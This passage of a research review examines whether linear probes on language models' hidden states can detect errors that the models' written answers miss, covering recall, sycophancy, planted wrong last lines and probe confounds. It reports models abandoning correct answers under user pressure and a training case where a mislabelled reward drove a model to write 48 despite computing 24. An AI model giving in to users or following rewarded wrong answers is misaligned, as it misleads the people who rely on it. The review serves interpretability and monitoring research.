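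The definition also counts only the model's top choice. In a separate run with 256 tokens of filler, the right word's score was on average 1.81 below that of the highest-scoring alternative. This difference means the right word had about a sixth of the alternative's probability, so it was often not far behind. With 512 tokens, the average difference was 7.26, which means the right word had less than a thousandth of the alternative's probability. The results at 512 tokens are therefore better evidence of a conflict, even though the probe was right only 39.0% of the time.

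The probe's success doesn't quite show that the model had connected the word to KEY1, because the question in the published template is always about the first key. A probe could do well by finding the word that appeared in the prompt but wasn't the competitor, without any information about which key it belonged to. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), which compares probes with models' yes-or-no answers to causal questions, sets a stricter standard. The same probe has to give the opposite answer when the causal direction is reversed in an otherwise matched question, and control probes have to perform at chance.

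### A preference for recent words

Karim and colleagues attribute many of the errors to recency bias, a tendency to choose the word that appeared most recently. Their filler made such errors more likely because it repeated the competing word 12 times. But when the filler was a single repeated token, in 79% of Qwen's errors at 256 tokens, the next token wasn't any of the candidate words.

The model seems to have the most trouble when two words have both been values and the wrong one is closer to the question. Repetition alone doesn't seem to explain the wrong choices. With only one key, and a competing word that appeared in the filler but was never a key's value, the right word still ranked first among the candidates in 90.7% of trials at 256 tokens.

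To find where the competing word gains its advantage, the researchers copied activations from runs with random filler into runs full of decoys. Copying the output of late attention layers tended to help the right word. Copying the output of the last feed-forward block hurt it in Qwen and Gemma, but not in Llama. These results partly fit the idea that late layers override earlier ones.

With 1,024 tokens of filler before the question, Qwen answered 0 of 400 questions about KEY1 correctly. When the researchers restated the key's value every 128 tokens in the filler, it answered 399 correctly. On the task that asked for a key's first value, the same change raised accuracy from 0% to 76.3%.

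The repair shows that Qwen could use the word when it was nearby, but not that the distant word was still available. Restating the value puts fresh information close to the question, and Karim and colleagues say that it increases the available information. The original information may still have been present and only needed a better route to the output. However, their probe results stop at 512 tokens, where accuracy had already fallen to 39.0%, so nobody knows how much a probe could have recovered at 1,024.

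The repair also failed once. With 2,048 tokens of filler, restating a key's first value raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy at naming it only from 0% to 0.3%. Karim and colleagues found that the model had stopped answering with candidate words at all. On a more natural task of looking something up in notes, restating the value raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 74.0% to 100% at 1,024 tokens, but Llama 3.1 8B's only from 43.5% to 58.0%.

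In an example from the paper's appendix that is closer to a reasoning chain, a model counted the letter r in "strawberry" in a long written trace. The model kept a correct count for the word in the trace, but its final answer was 6 in one long trace and 8 in a longer one. Karim and colleagues suggest that the model reported a total for a larger part of the trace instead of the count for one word.

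### When the chain is right and the answer is wrong

Several studies of reasoning chains describe this kind of failure, but most of them compare one piece of text with another, which doesn't test for a gap between hidden states and output. If a chain correctly concludes "C" and the final answer is "D", the right answer reached the output before the model gave the wrong one.

| Situation | Where the right answer is | Hidden states measured? |
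|---|---|---|
| Recalling a distant word | Final hidden state, according to a probe | Yes |
| A user doubts the answer | Written chain, and the token probabilities after it | No |
| A wrong last line follows correct steps | Written steps | No |
| A long chain of logical operations | Last written step | No |
| Training rewarded a wrong answer | Written chain | Yes, but the signal found was for the wrong answer |

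Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, tested what happens when a user keeps challenging a model's correct answer. The model faced eight rounds of pressure without new evidence, such as "Are you sure?", an appeal to experts or a suggested wrong answer. Qwen3-32B, also the main model under test, then read only the reasoning chain and reported which answer the chain reached.

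In one case, Qwen3-32B was asked where tonsillar tissue is commonly found, and the correct option in the answer key was C. After the prompt "Are you sure?", the model worked through the options again in its chain of thought and concluded C, but answered D in its reply.

On a set of 700 general-knowledge questions, Qwen's chain was still right in 50.7% of the cases where its answer first changed from right to wrong. With reasoning switched off, the figure was 12.8%. On harder multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, the figures were 50.0% and 14.6%. Because Qwen had judged its own chains, GPT-4o checked 100 of the cases with a right chain and a wrong answer. It agreed with Qwen on 86, found no clear conclusion in 13 and disagreed on one.

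Reasoning seems to make conflicts between chain and answer a much larger share of failures mainly by removing other failures, although Li and colleagues conclude that it creates the gap. With reasoning, the chain was right in about 34 of the 67 first changes. Without it, the text supported the right answer in about 23 of 179. Reasoning therefore raised the number of these conflicts only modestly, while other failures fell from about 156 to about 33.

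The format of the reasoning matters too. Gemma 4 31B, which wrote its reasoning in the same reply as its answer, had a correct chain in only about a fifth of its first changes. Qwen with reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B, which write their chains in a separate block, had a correct chain in half or more, except on GSM8K, where Qwen's share was 32% of 25 changes. The samples for Gemma and GPT-OSS were small, with between 9 and 21 changes on each question set. Li and colleagues note that the last step in arithmetic usually is the answer, so the two are less likely to conflict.

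### Right probabilities before a wrong answer

Li and colleagues also compared the token probabilities of the possible answer letters right after Qwen's chain, just before it gave its answer. In 84% of the cases where the chain was correct but the answer was wrong, the correct letter was the most probable. Its average probability was 0.82.

Here the token probabilities favor the right letter but the written answer is still wrong, whereas in the milk example the probabilities favored the wrong number.

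The result is also puzzling because a model draws its answer from these same probabilities. Some of the cases could be unlucky draws, since they were rare. Qwen had to answer some 560 questions eight more times, and about 34 first changes were of this kind. The test conditions may also have differed from those in the original run. Li and colleagues suggest that late attention to the user's suggested letter overrides the right one. The errors do cluster in the rounds where the user names a wrong letter, which chance wouldn't explain, but the study includes no hidden-state measurements that could confirm the mechanism.

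One possible repair, rewriting the answer to match the chain, lowered overall accuracy on the general-knowledge questions by 2.6 points. It corrected 13% of the answers it was applied to and harmed 56%. Li and colleagues explain that a chain written under pressure mentions both the user's wrong option and the right one, so a rewrite can pick up either. If "harm" means that a right answer became wrong, then the answer was often better than the chain when the two conflicted.

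Pressure from a user can also change the chain of thought. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text by having a user simply assert a wrong answer. The reasoning itself shifted to that answer 31% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash Preview and 79% of the time for GPT-5.4 Mini.

*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) measures hidden states in models that give in to users. In four reasoning models, probes detected the passages tied to giving in more easily than those tied to correct answers. The difference was 3 to 6 percentage points in three models and 13.5 in the fourth. The paper's explanation, which is a hypothesis, is that a model has to suppress the right answer to agree with the user, and that this leaves a trace. But a probe can detect agreement with a mistaken user even if the hidden state contains no right answer, for example because such agreement involves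 a distinctive kind of reasoning.

### The last answer written

A model may also fail to output a correct result because a wrong one appears later in the text. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) took complete solutions to GSM8K problems, kept every correct step, and changed only the last line to state a wrong answer. Models then had to answer each problem with the altered solution in their prompt.

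| Model | Answers that repeat the wrong last line |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 98% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73% |
| Qwen3-14B | 48% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1% |

The larger models mostly did not repeat the wrong answer, so this may be a weakness of small models. The percentages also depend on how the wrong line is worded. Qwen2.5-7B repeated the wrong answer every time with one wording and 59% of the time with another.

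A second experiment with Qwen2.5-3B varied the steps and the last line separately. Accuracy was 100% when both were correct and 95% when only the steps were wrong. It fell to 40% when only the last line was wrong, and to 2% when both were wrong. The last line therefore mattered far more than the steps, but correct steps still raised accuracy from 2% to 40% when the last line was wrong.

Qwen2.5-7B repeated the wrong answer 59% of the time when it came last, but only 2% of the time when Garcia moved it to a header above the question. This resembles the recency bias in the word-recall task. It also fits the training objective. In ordinary text, the writer usually goes on to use the number that follows "The answer is" at the end of a solution, so copying that number is a good way to predict what comes next.

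The model's steps do help it produce the answer. Garcia interrupted Qwen2.5-3B at different points in its own chains and asked for the answer. The model was right 2% of the time after one step, 14% after two and 27% after three, compared with 56% after a complete chain. But once an answer is in the text, small models tend to copy it without checking it against the steps. Qwen2.5-3B did this with its own chains too, following a planted wrong last line 69% of the time.

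Garcia measured only text, so we can't tell from the results whether the right answer was still decodable from the hidden states when a model repeated the wrong one. Repeating the wrong answer also isn't always a failure, because a user who supplies a solution ending in "The answer is 25" may expect the model to report that solution's answer.

### A correct last step and the opposite answer

In Garcia's experiments, the researcher supplied the wrong line, but in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026) found a model that contradicted its own steps without being given an error. They invented names for logical operators, such as TARN, which is true only if both inputs are false. They gave each model the operator's definition and had it evaluate a chain of operations, one after another.

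Claude Sonnet 4 made 31 errors on 450 problems with seven operations each. In all 31, every written step was correct and the last one evaluated to "True", but the stated answer was "False". On problems that mixed different operators in one chain, 17 of 19 errors also had correct steps and a wrong answer.

The text contained the information needed for a right answer. The researchers showed Claude each of the 31 chains in a new conversation and asked what value the last step had produced. Claude answered correctly every time, and GPT-4o did so for 30 of the chains. A more detailed prompt, which made Claude look up each operation in a table and fill in the result, eliminated the errors, which fell from 34 to 0 on one set of 300 problems.

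Since all the errors went from "True" to "False", they can't be random slips between two equally likely words. Rao and colleagues suggest that Claude falls back on "False" when uncertainty builds up over a long chain. That would explain the direction of the errors, but not why accuracy recovered almost completely with eight or more operations. They propose that Claude becomes more cautious with longer chains, but they didn't test this.

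They also call the problem structural, because its overall rate hardly changed with the sampling temperature. But when they repeated the 31 original problems at temperature 0, only 46% failed again in the same way. Many of these problems must be close to the boundary between a right and a wrong answer. Token probabilities at the final word might have shown how close, but the study compares only the written steps with the written answer.

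### Rewarding the wrong answer

Training can also push a model towards a particular wrong answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports several cases of "answer thrashing" during training, in which the model switched back and forth between two answers.

In the published example, the model repeatedly calculated the correct area of a triangle, 24, and then wrote 48. Its chain of thought included the sentences "I keep writing 48 by accident" and "I think a demon has possessed me". In its final reply, it derived 24 again and then gave the area as 48 cm².

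The label used to grade this problem was wrong, so during training the model had earned a higher reward for answering 48. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded outputs more likely, whether or not they are correct. Anthropic often saw the behavior on problems with incorrect labels. It did not see distress of this kind in ordinary pilot use, and it doesn't expect the behavior to be common outside training.

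Researchers at the company then examined the model's activations using an attribution graph, which estimates how much different internal features contribute to an output. A feature is a pattern of activity that the researchers can associate with a meaning. Using the graph, they traced the answer 48 back to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model was reading the problem. They also applied an activation oracle, a tool that describes activations in words, to a token in the problem statement. Its descriptions included the phrase "the standard answer is 48".

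Both results support Anthropic's interpretation that the model had memorized a wrong answer. The triangle problem is the reverse of the milk example, where the text contains the wrong answer and the hidden states contain a sign that something is wrong. In the triangle problem, the model had written the right answer in its chain while its activations pushed strongly towards the wrong one. Reading out more of the hidden state at the start of this problem would have produced the wrong answer, 48.

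The researchers also found other features that were active during answer thrashing. One, related to panic and anxiety, was also active in many long reasoning chains that expressed no distress. Another was related to admitting mistakes such as typing errors. These features may be responses to the conflict, and nothing in the analysis suggests that they caused the wrong answer.

The attribution graph comes from a single transcript, and such graphs only estimate what influences what. Anthropic doesn't report switching off the "say 48" feature to see whether the model would then answer 24, which would be a more direct test of the explanation.

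## Do the probes read truth or something that accompanies it?

The probe that flagged the milk chain learned from chains with right and wrong answers. Chains with wrong answers also tend to be longer and come from harder questions, and the model often writes them with less confidence. A probe could score well by detecting any of these differences without detecting an error in the reasoning.

Researchers have tested several properties that often accompany truth, and these account for much of what probes detect. Some signal usually remains after controlling for them, but it is often small, and the probes do little better than chance on certain mistakes that models make confidently.

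### Recall

A model can get a fact wrong because it has stored almost nothing about the subject, or because it has stored a misleading association. Asked where a little-known Brenda Johnston was born, it may guess Portland. Asked where Barack Obama was born, it may answer Chicago, since the two names so often appear together. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, and reveal little about whether the recalled answer is true. (Their example of correct recall is that Obama studied in Chicago. He taught law there but studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, so the example is itself an error of the second kind.)

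The researchers had LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 sentences, each about one fact from Wikidata. When an answer was wrong, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how far the next-token distribution moved, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JS}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{M(v)} + \frac{1}{2} \sum_v Q(v) \log \frac{Q(v)}{M(v)}, \qquad M = \frac{P + Q}{2}$$

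$P$ is the distribution before the block and $Q$ the one after it, so the result is 0 if nothing changes. If the distribution moved further than it did on average for correct answers, they counted the error as associated. This applied to 1,406 of LLaMA's 8,787 errors. They then tested how well different scores separate each kind of error from correct answers:

| AUROC | LLaMA, associated errors | LLaMA, other errors | Mistral, associated errors | Mistral, other errors |
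|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The probes detect most errors that come from missing knowledge but detect other errors poorly. Associated errors are also most common on popular subjects, which people probably ask about most.

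The way the researchers sorted the errors makes the associated errors look especially hard to detect. If blocking attention leaves the model split evenly between two words, the divergence is 0.10 when the original probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1, but only 0.005 when they were 0.6 and 0.4. Errors with a large divergence therefore tend to be confident ones, which helps explain why the probability of the answer doesn't identify them.

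The result weakens the comparison between hidden states and token probabilities less than it appears to. On LLaMA's associated errors, the best probe scores 0.20 higher than the answer's probability, compared with 0.07 higher on the other errors. The probe's training may explain part of this, but a modest signal seems to remain where the model is confidently wrong.

### Text, length and difficulty

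A model computes its hidden states from text, so a probe may detect features that a reader could see in the same text. Subhnil and colleagues measured how well the text alone predicts whether an answer is right. They had the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 write about 144,000 long chains each for hard mathematics problems, and trained a probe to predict whether the final answer was right. Its AUROC was 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as the frequency of self-checks and backtracking and the position of the answer, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger.

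Before running the comparison, the researchers decided to credit a probe with using hidden information only if it beat the best alternative by at least 0.05. The probe missed that margin, although the difference was too large to be chance. Combining its score with the text classifier also improved the classifier's predictions. After the researchers removed the influence of five variables, including length and difficulty, the probe's AUROC was still 0.73 for the smaller model and 0.72 for the larger. So the probe detects something more than these variables, but most of its performance can be matched without access to the model's internal representations.

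Villuri and colleagues found a similar result when models write free answers, with ten features of the visible text matching or beating the probes. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states improved predictions of correctness over features of the prompt by at most about three percentage points, and made them 2.5 points worse on one group of obscure questions. Probes were better at predicting whether the model would refuse to answer or make something up. The paper's explanation is that refusing is the model's own decision, which its late hidden states must contain, while correctness depends on facts outside the model.

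Question difficulty is a particular problem for probes that read the start of a chain. Kirin found that early hidden states added little across questions once the baseline included difficulty, but they still helped separate right from wrong answers to the same question. Bulut found no such signal after four tokens. The two studies used different models and read the states at different points, so both results could be right.

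### Three ways for a chain to fail

Subhnil and colleagues also asked which wrong chains a probe catches. They sorted the failures using their estimates of the chance of success, based on 8 or 16 continuations from many points in each chain. If $V_t$ is the success rate after step $t$, the best value still ahead is

$$V_t^* = \max_{t' \geq t} V_{t'}$$

The chain becomes unrecoverable at the first step where $V_t^*$ is 0.1 or less. Taking the maximum over later steps means that a temporary dip doesn't count.

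| Success rate at the start and after steps 1 to 4 | Kind of failure |
|---|---|
| 0.05, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Capability gap: the model could hardly solve the problem at all |
| 0.6, 0.5, 0.7, 0.05, 0 | Fatal step: the third step loses the solution |
| 0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.4, 0.25 | Near miss: another attempt could still have succeeded |

The table uses the study's categories, but its numbers are invented. The study calls the fatal step the "PIT step". Capability gaps were the most common failure for both models, followed by fatal steps.

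The researchers counted an error as missed if, at the end of the chain, the probe still gave the answer at least a 0.5 chance of being right. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe missed 80% of capability gaps, 81% of chains with a fatal step and 47% of near misses.

A well-calibrated probe can still have such high miss rates. If 100 chains each get a score of 0.7, about 30 of them should be wrong, and a cutoff of 0.5 misses all 30. Raising the cutoff would lower the miss rate but cause more false alarms.

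Of the three cases, the probe signalled error most for near misses, the errors that the model might still have corrected, and least for chains that had gone wrong for good. This may be because the probe partly responds to signs that the model is undecided. But controlling for length, difficulty and two other variables shrank the gap between fatal steps and near misses from 35 percentage points to 12.5 for the larger model, and from 22 to 4 for the smaller.

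A second probe on the same hidden states ranked the failures in the opposite order. For wrong chains, its training labels were the success rates of the continuations instead of the final outcome. The first probe scored a chain with a fatal step above a near miss 76% of the time, compared with 40% for the second. The probes also differed in design, so the labels may not fully explain the reversal. But someone who saw only one probe could easily have taken its ranking for the model's internal ranking of its errors.

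### A rule that beats the probes

Locating the fatal step would be a stricter test of whether a probe detects errors. Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe to predict that step from a finished chain. Their baseline was a rule that ignores the content and always picks the step a fixed fraction of the way through the chain. With a fraction of 0.75, the rule picks step 15 when the last step is step 20. A prediction counted as correct if it fell within two steps of the fatal one.

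On 2,289 held-out chains from the smaller model, the probe was correct 46.3% of the time and the length rule 46.9%. The probe was not more accurate than the rule in any of ten training runs. For the larger model, the researchers tested only a different kind of probe. Its two versions scored 42.9% and 40.5%, while the rule scored 50.3%.

The length rule does well because fatal steps tend to come late, on average about three quarters of the way through the chain. Noisy labels also make it hard to beat. Eight continuations give only a rough estimate of a success rate, and when the researchers labelled 815 chains twice, 84 got a different kind of failure the second time. The stored hidden states were also flawed. For about half of the chains, the state recorded for the last step came from an earlier step.

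Averaging several probes beat the length rule by 2.6 percentage points in one of two training setups, so the hidden states probably hold a little information about where the chain failed. They hold much more about whether it failed, as one would expect if the probe mainly tracks general features of the chain.

### Solutions that fool the model

In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) had models grade solutions with right answers but flawed reasoning. They produced these by shuffling the steps of correct solutions, deleting a necessary step, removing a premise from the question, or having another model write a circular argument. In one problem, a collection of 60 toy vehicles has twice as many cars as trucks, and the task is to find the number of trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave full marks to a solution that appealed to a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and asserted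 that the answer must be 20.

Nine leading models correctly identified at least 90% of sound solutions, but between 25% (OpenAI's o1) and 83% (Claude Fable 5) of flawed ones. The 195 people who took a version of the test correctly identified 75% of the flawed solutions.

The researchers then trained a probe on the open model GPT-OSS-20B to predict whether a solution's reasoning was valid. The probe used the model's hidden state at the end of the solution, before the model began grading. They trained it only on sound solutions that the model had accepted and flawed ones that it had rejected. The probe was 89% accurate on held-out solutions of these two kinds, but it was right less than half the time on flawed solutions that the model had accepted.

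This kind of test is decisive for the claim that hidden states and output disagree. Suppose a model accepts 60 sound solutions, rejects 30 flawed ones and accepts 10 flawed ones. A probe that only predicts the model's verdict will classify 90 of the 100 solutions correctly. To show that it detects flaws, it would have to do well on the 10 flawed solutions that the model accepted, where the verdict is wrong. Similarly, a probe for reasoning errors could be trained on probable right steps and improbable wrong ones, then tested on probable wrong steps like the one in the milk chain.

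A probe that fails this test may have learned the verdict even though the hidden states also contain the truth. Sun, Yeo and colleagues therefore trained a second probe on data that included the fooled cases. For GPT-OSS-20B, this probe's accuracy on those cases was still near chance, so a linear probe apparently couldn't separate them from sound solutions even when trained with the correct labels.

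An appendix complicates this conclusion. It compares the model's verdicts with a probe trained on all the groups, separately for each flaw:

| Flaw | Model's verdict correct | Probe correct |
|---|---|---|
| Circular argument | 93.7% | 97.3% |
| Missing premise | 68.2% | 66.4% |
| Shuffled steps | 22.8% | 84.0% |
| Missing step | 41.1% | 56.9% |

Even if the probe was right every time the model was, it must have detected at least 79% of the shuffled solutions that the model misjudged. This can be consistent with the near-chance result. If the four flaws were also equally common, the probe would have detected about 46% of all the flawed solutions that the model misjudged, because its failures on missing premises and missing steps would offset its success on shuffled steps.

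For one kind of flaw, shuffled steps, the hidden states seem to contradict the verdict. But this flaw is also the easiest to recognize from layout alone, since the last line before the answer is often not the one that produces it. A classifier given only the text would show how much of the 84% comes from layout.

The researchers also tested whether the right answer misled the models into accepting flawed solutions. They took flawed solutions that a model had accepted and replaced the hidden states at the answer with those from a copy in which the answer was one higher. Across four models, this turned 52% to 86% of the verdicts into rejections. The answer clearly influences the verdict, but a changed verdict doesn't mean that the model noticed the flaw, because a solution with a wrong answer deserves rejection anyway. In one example, the solution was full of empty jargon, but the patched model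 rejected it because of a wrong coefficient.

### The model's own confidence

A probe might also recover only the confidence already present in the model's output. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested 15 open models on yes-or-no claims with thinking switched off. For each model and dataset, they kept the half of the claims where the probability of "Yes" was furthest from 0.5. They then subtracted the AUROC of the model's own confidence from the AUROC of a probe.

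They used two kinds of linear probe. The mean-difference probe takes the average hidden state for true claims minus the average for false ones as its direction, and the other is a logistic regression like the one in the milk example. The table gives the median advantage over the models:

| Dataset | Confident answers that were wrong | Mean-difference probe | Logistic probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 39% | +0.18 | +0.30 |
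| Geometry of Truth (short facts) | 12% | +0.03 | +0.13 |
| BoolQ (reading questions) | 17% | +0.02 | +0.12 |
| RTE (whether a text implies a claim) | 26% | +0.05 | +0.02 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 18% | +0.01 | +0.07 |

TruthfulQA is the only dataset where both probes show a clear advantage for every model. Gorbett and colleagues point out that models are confidently wrong unusually often on this dataset, so a probe has more errors to find. On the other datasets, confident answers are usually right, and confidence already ranks the claims well. The probes were also trained on labelled claims from TruthfulQA, so they could have learned what popular misconceptions tend to look like.

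The advantage varies widely by model. For the old and fairly weak GPT-J, the logistic probe gained between 0.21 and 0.54. For Llama-405B, the largest model, it never gained more than 0.06. Size isn't the only factor, since the logistic probe gained at least 0.31 on every set tested with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Other studies estimate how much of a probe's signal the output already contains. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for output confidence removed an average of 60.3% of the probe's signal across 14 models. The rest varied with the model's architecture and training, and Carmichael couldn't recover it from the output.

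*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) fits an entropy score to labelled data, so the probe is no longer the only method with that training. Both methods predict whether a misleading shortcut in a physics question sways the model's answer, which is related to correctness but not the same. The fitted entropy score had an AUROC of 0.727 and the probe about 0.760. With only 135 groups of questions, the uncertainty interval for the difference ran from −0.074 to 0.141, so the probe may have had no real advantage.

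Gorbett and colleagues compared the errors of probes on different models. Mean-difference probes on two models accepted the same false claim 9.1% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the models' outputs. The probes' rate was lower only because they were more accurate, and their errors were at least as correlated as those of the outputs (0.28 against 0.25). Errors that came mostly from random quirks of each probe would rarely coincide. The probes may share a cue such as familiar wording, or some of the claims may be hard for any model.

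### A different direction for each task

If probes detected truth in general, a probe trained on one task should work on others. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof et al., 2025) tested this with linear probes trained on seven question sets, covering general knowledge, reading, biology and arithmetic. Probes trained on one set of trivia questions worked on similar trivia sets. In most other cases, a probe used on a different question set did much worse than one trained on that set.

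The weights of the probes differed too. Their cosine similarity was below 0.5 for most pairs of tasks, but above 0.7 for two sets of trivia questions. Probes with more similar weights also transferred better to each other's tasks (correlation 0.59). Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, report similarities below 0.15 between three tasks in two small models, though a third model showed partial overlap. They have since retitled the paper *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, which suggests a less favourable view of such probes.

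"Orthogonal" is a strong word for a similarity below 0.5. Each hidden state in the main experiment of Azizian and colleagues has 3,584 numbers. Two random directions in a space that large typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so a value of 0.3 would be a substantial overlap. The researchers also trained probes with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, and found that probes for different tasks kept almost entirely different numbers. But this penalty tends to keep one of several interchangeable numbers and drop the rest, so two probes can use different numbers to read the same thing.

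A better argument is that more varied training didn't solve the problem. Probes trained on six tasks still did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that task, and no weighted combination of the six separate probes could replace that probe. When the researchers plotted the hidden states, they clustered mainly by task and only secondarily by whether the answer was right.

Some probes transfer better. *ReProbe*, trained only on mathematics, worked on planning, and the probes of Zhang and colleagues could rank competition answers after training on logic puzzles. A probe that fails to transfer can still be useful, because arithmetic and biology may have different but genuine signs of error. But such failures are evidence against a single truth signal that one probe could detect in every domain.

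### Decoding and believing

A probe can also fail after a change much smaller than a new task. The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment with true and false statements. Azizian and colleagues report that accuracy fell by roughly 20% when the statements contained negations. A probe that had learned which words belong together would make this kind of mistake, because it would give a high score to "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia" and probably also to "The city of Krasnodar is not in Russia".

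In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann raise conceptual as well as empirical objections. Even an accurate probe shows only that a property of a sentence can be decoded from the model's activity, not that the model believes the sentence. The hidden states also encode the sentence's length, which nobody would call a belief. We would expect a belief at least to persist when the sentence is reworded, fit with the model's other states, and influence what the model does.

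Consistency is a useful test, but a consistent probe can still be wrong. Gorbett and colleagues gave probes pairs of claims of which exactly one was true, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". The test catches a probe that accepts both claims, but misses one that accepts only the false claim. On BoolQ, when the mean-difference probes of two models accepted the same false claim, both rejected the true one in 73% of cases and both accepted it in only 5%. The researchers had trained these probes on both claims of each pair, which encouraged consistency.

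### What template-built data can show

Some of the most striking gaps between hidden states and output come from artificial data. For example, Villuri and colleagues built logical arguments from templates and found that a probe could identify the valid conclusions, while the model answered YES every time.

Templates can remove hints that natural text nearly always contains. For their task about moves on a grid, Villuri and colleagues used correct final positions from other items as the wrong answers. A classifier given only the proposed position scored 0.500, so any success of the hidden-state probe had to depend on how the position related to the moves.

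Because the arguments vary so little, a probe may learn a regularity of the template instead of validity in general. Testing on new argument structures only partly rules this out, because the same author designed all the structures. Servedio et al. (2025) make a related criticism of research on true and false statements. They argue that synthetic datasets lack realism, which limits how far the results apply to text a model generates itself.

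Short, uniform statements are also easier for probes. Gorbett and colleagues used truth probes to rank claims that two models' probes had both accepted. The average AUROC for separating true claims from false ones was 0.98 on Geometry of Truth, where a typical claim has 11 tokens, but 0.81 on BoolQ, where a typical claim has 121. Template-built data can therefore show that a model's hidden states contain certain information under tightly controlled conditions. Measuring how often that information conflicts with the output in ordinary reasoning requires the model's own reasoning chains.

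### Controls for probe studies

One common control does less than it seems to. Sun, Yeo and colleagues retrained their probe on random labels, and its accuracy fell to chance. This rules out memorization, but it can't rule out length, difficulty or confidence, because random labels have no connection with those either. Each rival explanation needs a test of its own:

| What the probe might detect | Control | Study that uses it |
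|---|---|---|
| Hard questions | Compare right and wrong answers to the same question | Kirin |
| Length and wording | Train a classifier on the text alone, with the same labels | Subhnil and colleagues |
| Output confidence | Fit a score based on token probabilities, with the same labels | *Confidence Without Cause* |
| The model's verdict | Train where verdict and truth agree, test where they differ | Sun, Yeo and colleagues |
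| Cues specific to one task | Test on other tasks | Azizian and colleagues |

The labels need checking as well. Villuri and colleagues found that heuristic labels can create a false probe signal that survives tests of transfer. For example, if an automatic grader marks every answer longer than one sentence as wrong, a probe that detects length will appear to detect correctness. It will also pass a test on new questions if the same grader marks them. When another model writes the wrong steps, it needs to write the correct ones too, or the probe may learn to recognize the writer.

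The choice of baseline can also change the result. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out that a weaker baseline makes the hidden states look more valuable, even when it makes the combined detector worse. The paper therefore recommends reporting four results: the best score from the output, the score from the hidden states, the score from both combined, and the gain of the combination over the output alone. Setting the smallest gain that will count before running the test, as Subhnil and colleagues did, keeps researchers from calling a difference of 0.03 a discovery afterwards.

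Several of these explanations could still be why the probe outperformed the log-probability for the model in the milk example, since only the probe was trained on labels and each chain answered a different problem. Researchers could sample several chains for each problem and train a second classifier on their token probabilities to see how much of the probe's advantage remains.

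## Can the hidden signal be used to correct answers?

A model's hidden states can contain a sign of a mistake that doesn't affect what the model writes next, so detecting the mistake with a probe doesn't by itself correct the answer. Using the probe's score to choose among the model's finished answers works fairly well. Pushing the hidden states along a probe's direction while the model writes had no clear effect in two recent tests, and one attempt to train a model to earn higher probe scores made it much less accurate.

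### An alarm that doesn't predict the outcome

Goel and colleagues tested both detection and repair on the same kind of error. They used a program to generate 500 arithmetic problems of two to four steps, each with a correct worked version. They also made 900 versions with a wrong result planted in one step, and the program recalculated all later steps from that result.

There were five kinds of error. In the milk problem, where 52 × 5 = 260, an off-by-one error would give 261, adding instead of multiplying would give 57, and an extra zero would give 2600. The other two kinds were confusing units, such as hours and minutes, and using the wrong part of a percentage, such as 70% instead of 30%.

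| AUROC | Probe detects the error | Best token-probability score detects it | Probe predicts a spoiled answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.985 | 0.574 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.993 | 0.622 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.994 | 0.587 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.990 | 0.637 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking mode | 0.989 | 0.694 | 0.50 |

When the researchers trained the probe on four kinds of error and tested it on the fifth, its AUROC stayed above 0.91 for every model, even for answers that were off by only one. The probe therefore doesn't just react to absurdly large numbers.

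The comparison with token probabilities is less fair. All six scores cover only the text the model wrote after the planted error, while the probe's input includes the error itself. A better test would use the probability the model gives to "261" right after "52 × 5 =", which is probably tiny. One of the scores, maximum entropy, also had an AUROC of exactly 0.500 for both Llama models, which may mean it hardly varied between texts.

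The probe performs at chance in the last column partly because all the chains in this test contain a planted error. The researchers trained the probe to recognize such errors, so it gives nearly all of these chains a high score. A probe trained on the outcomes might do better.

"Spoiled" is also a narrow label, covering only problems that the model solved without the planted error and failed with it. Without planted errors, the models solved only 23% to 31% of the problems, so many "unspoiled" chains also ended in wrong answers. Qwen3-4B's accuracy was 29.1% without planted errors and 27.9% with them, which implies that at least 60% of its unspoiled chains were wrong. The result shows that the probe can't identify which planted errors spoil an answer, but it doesn't show whether the probe can tell right answers from wrong ones.

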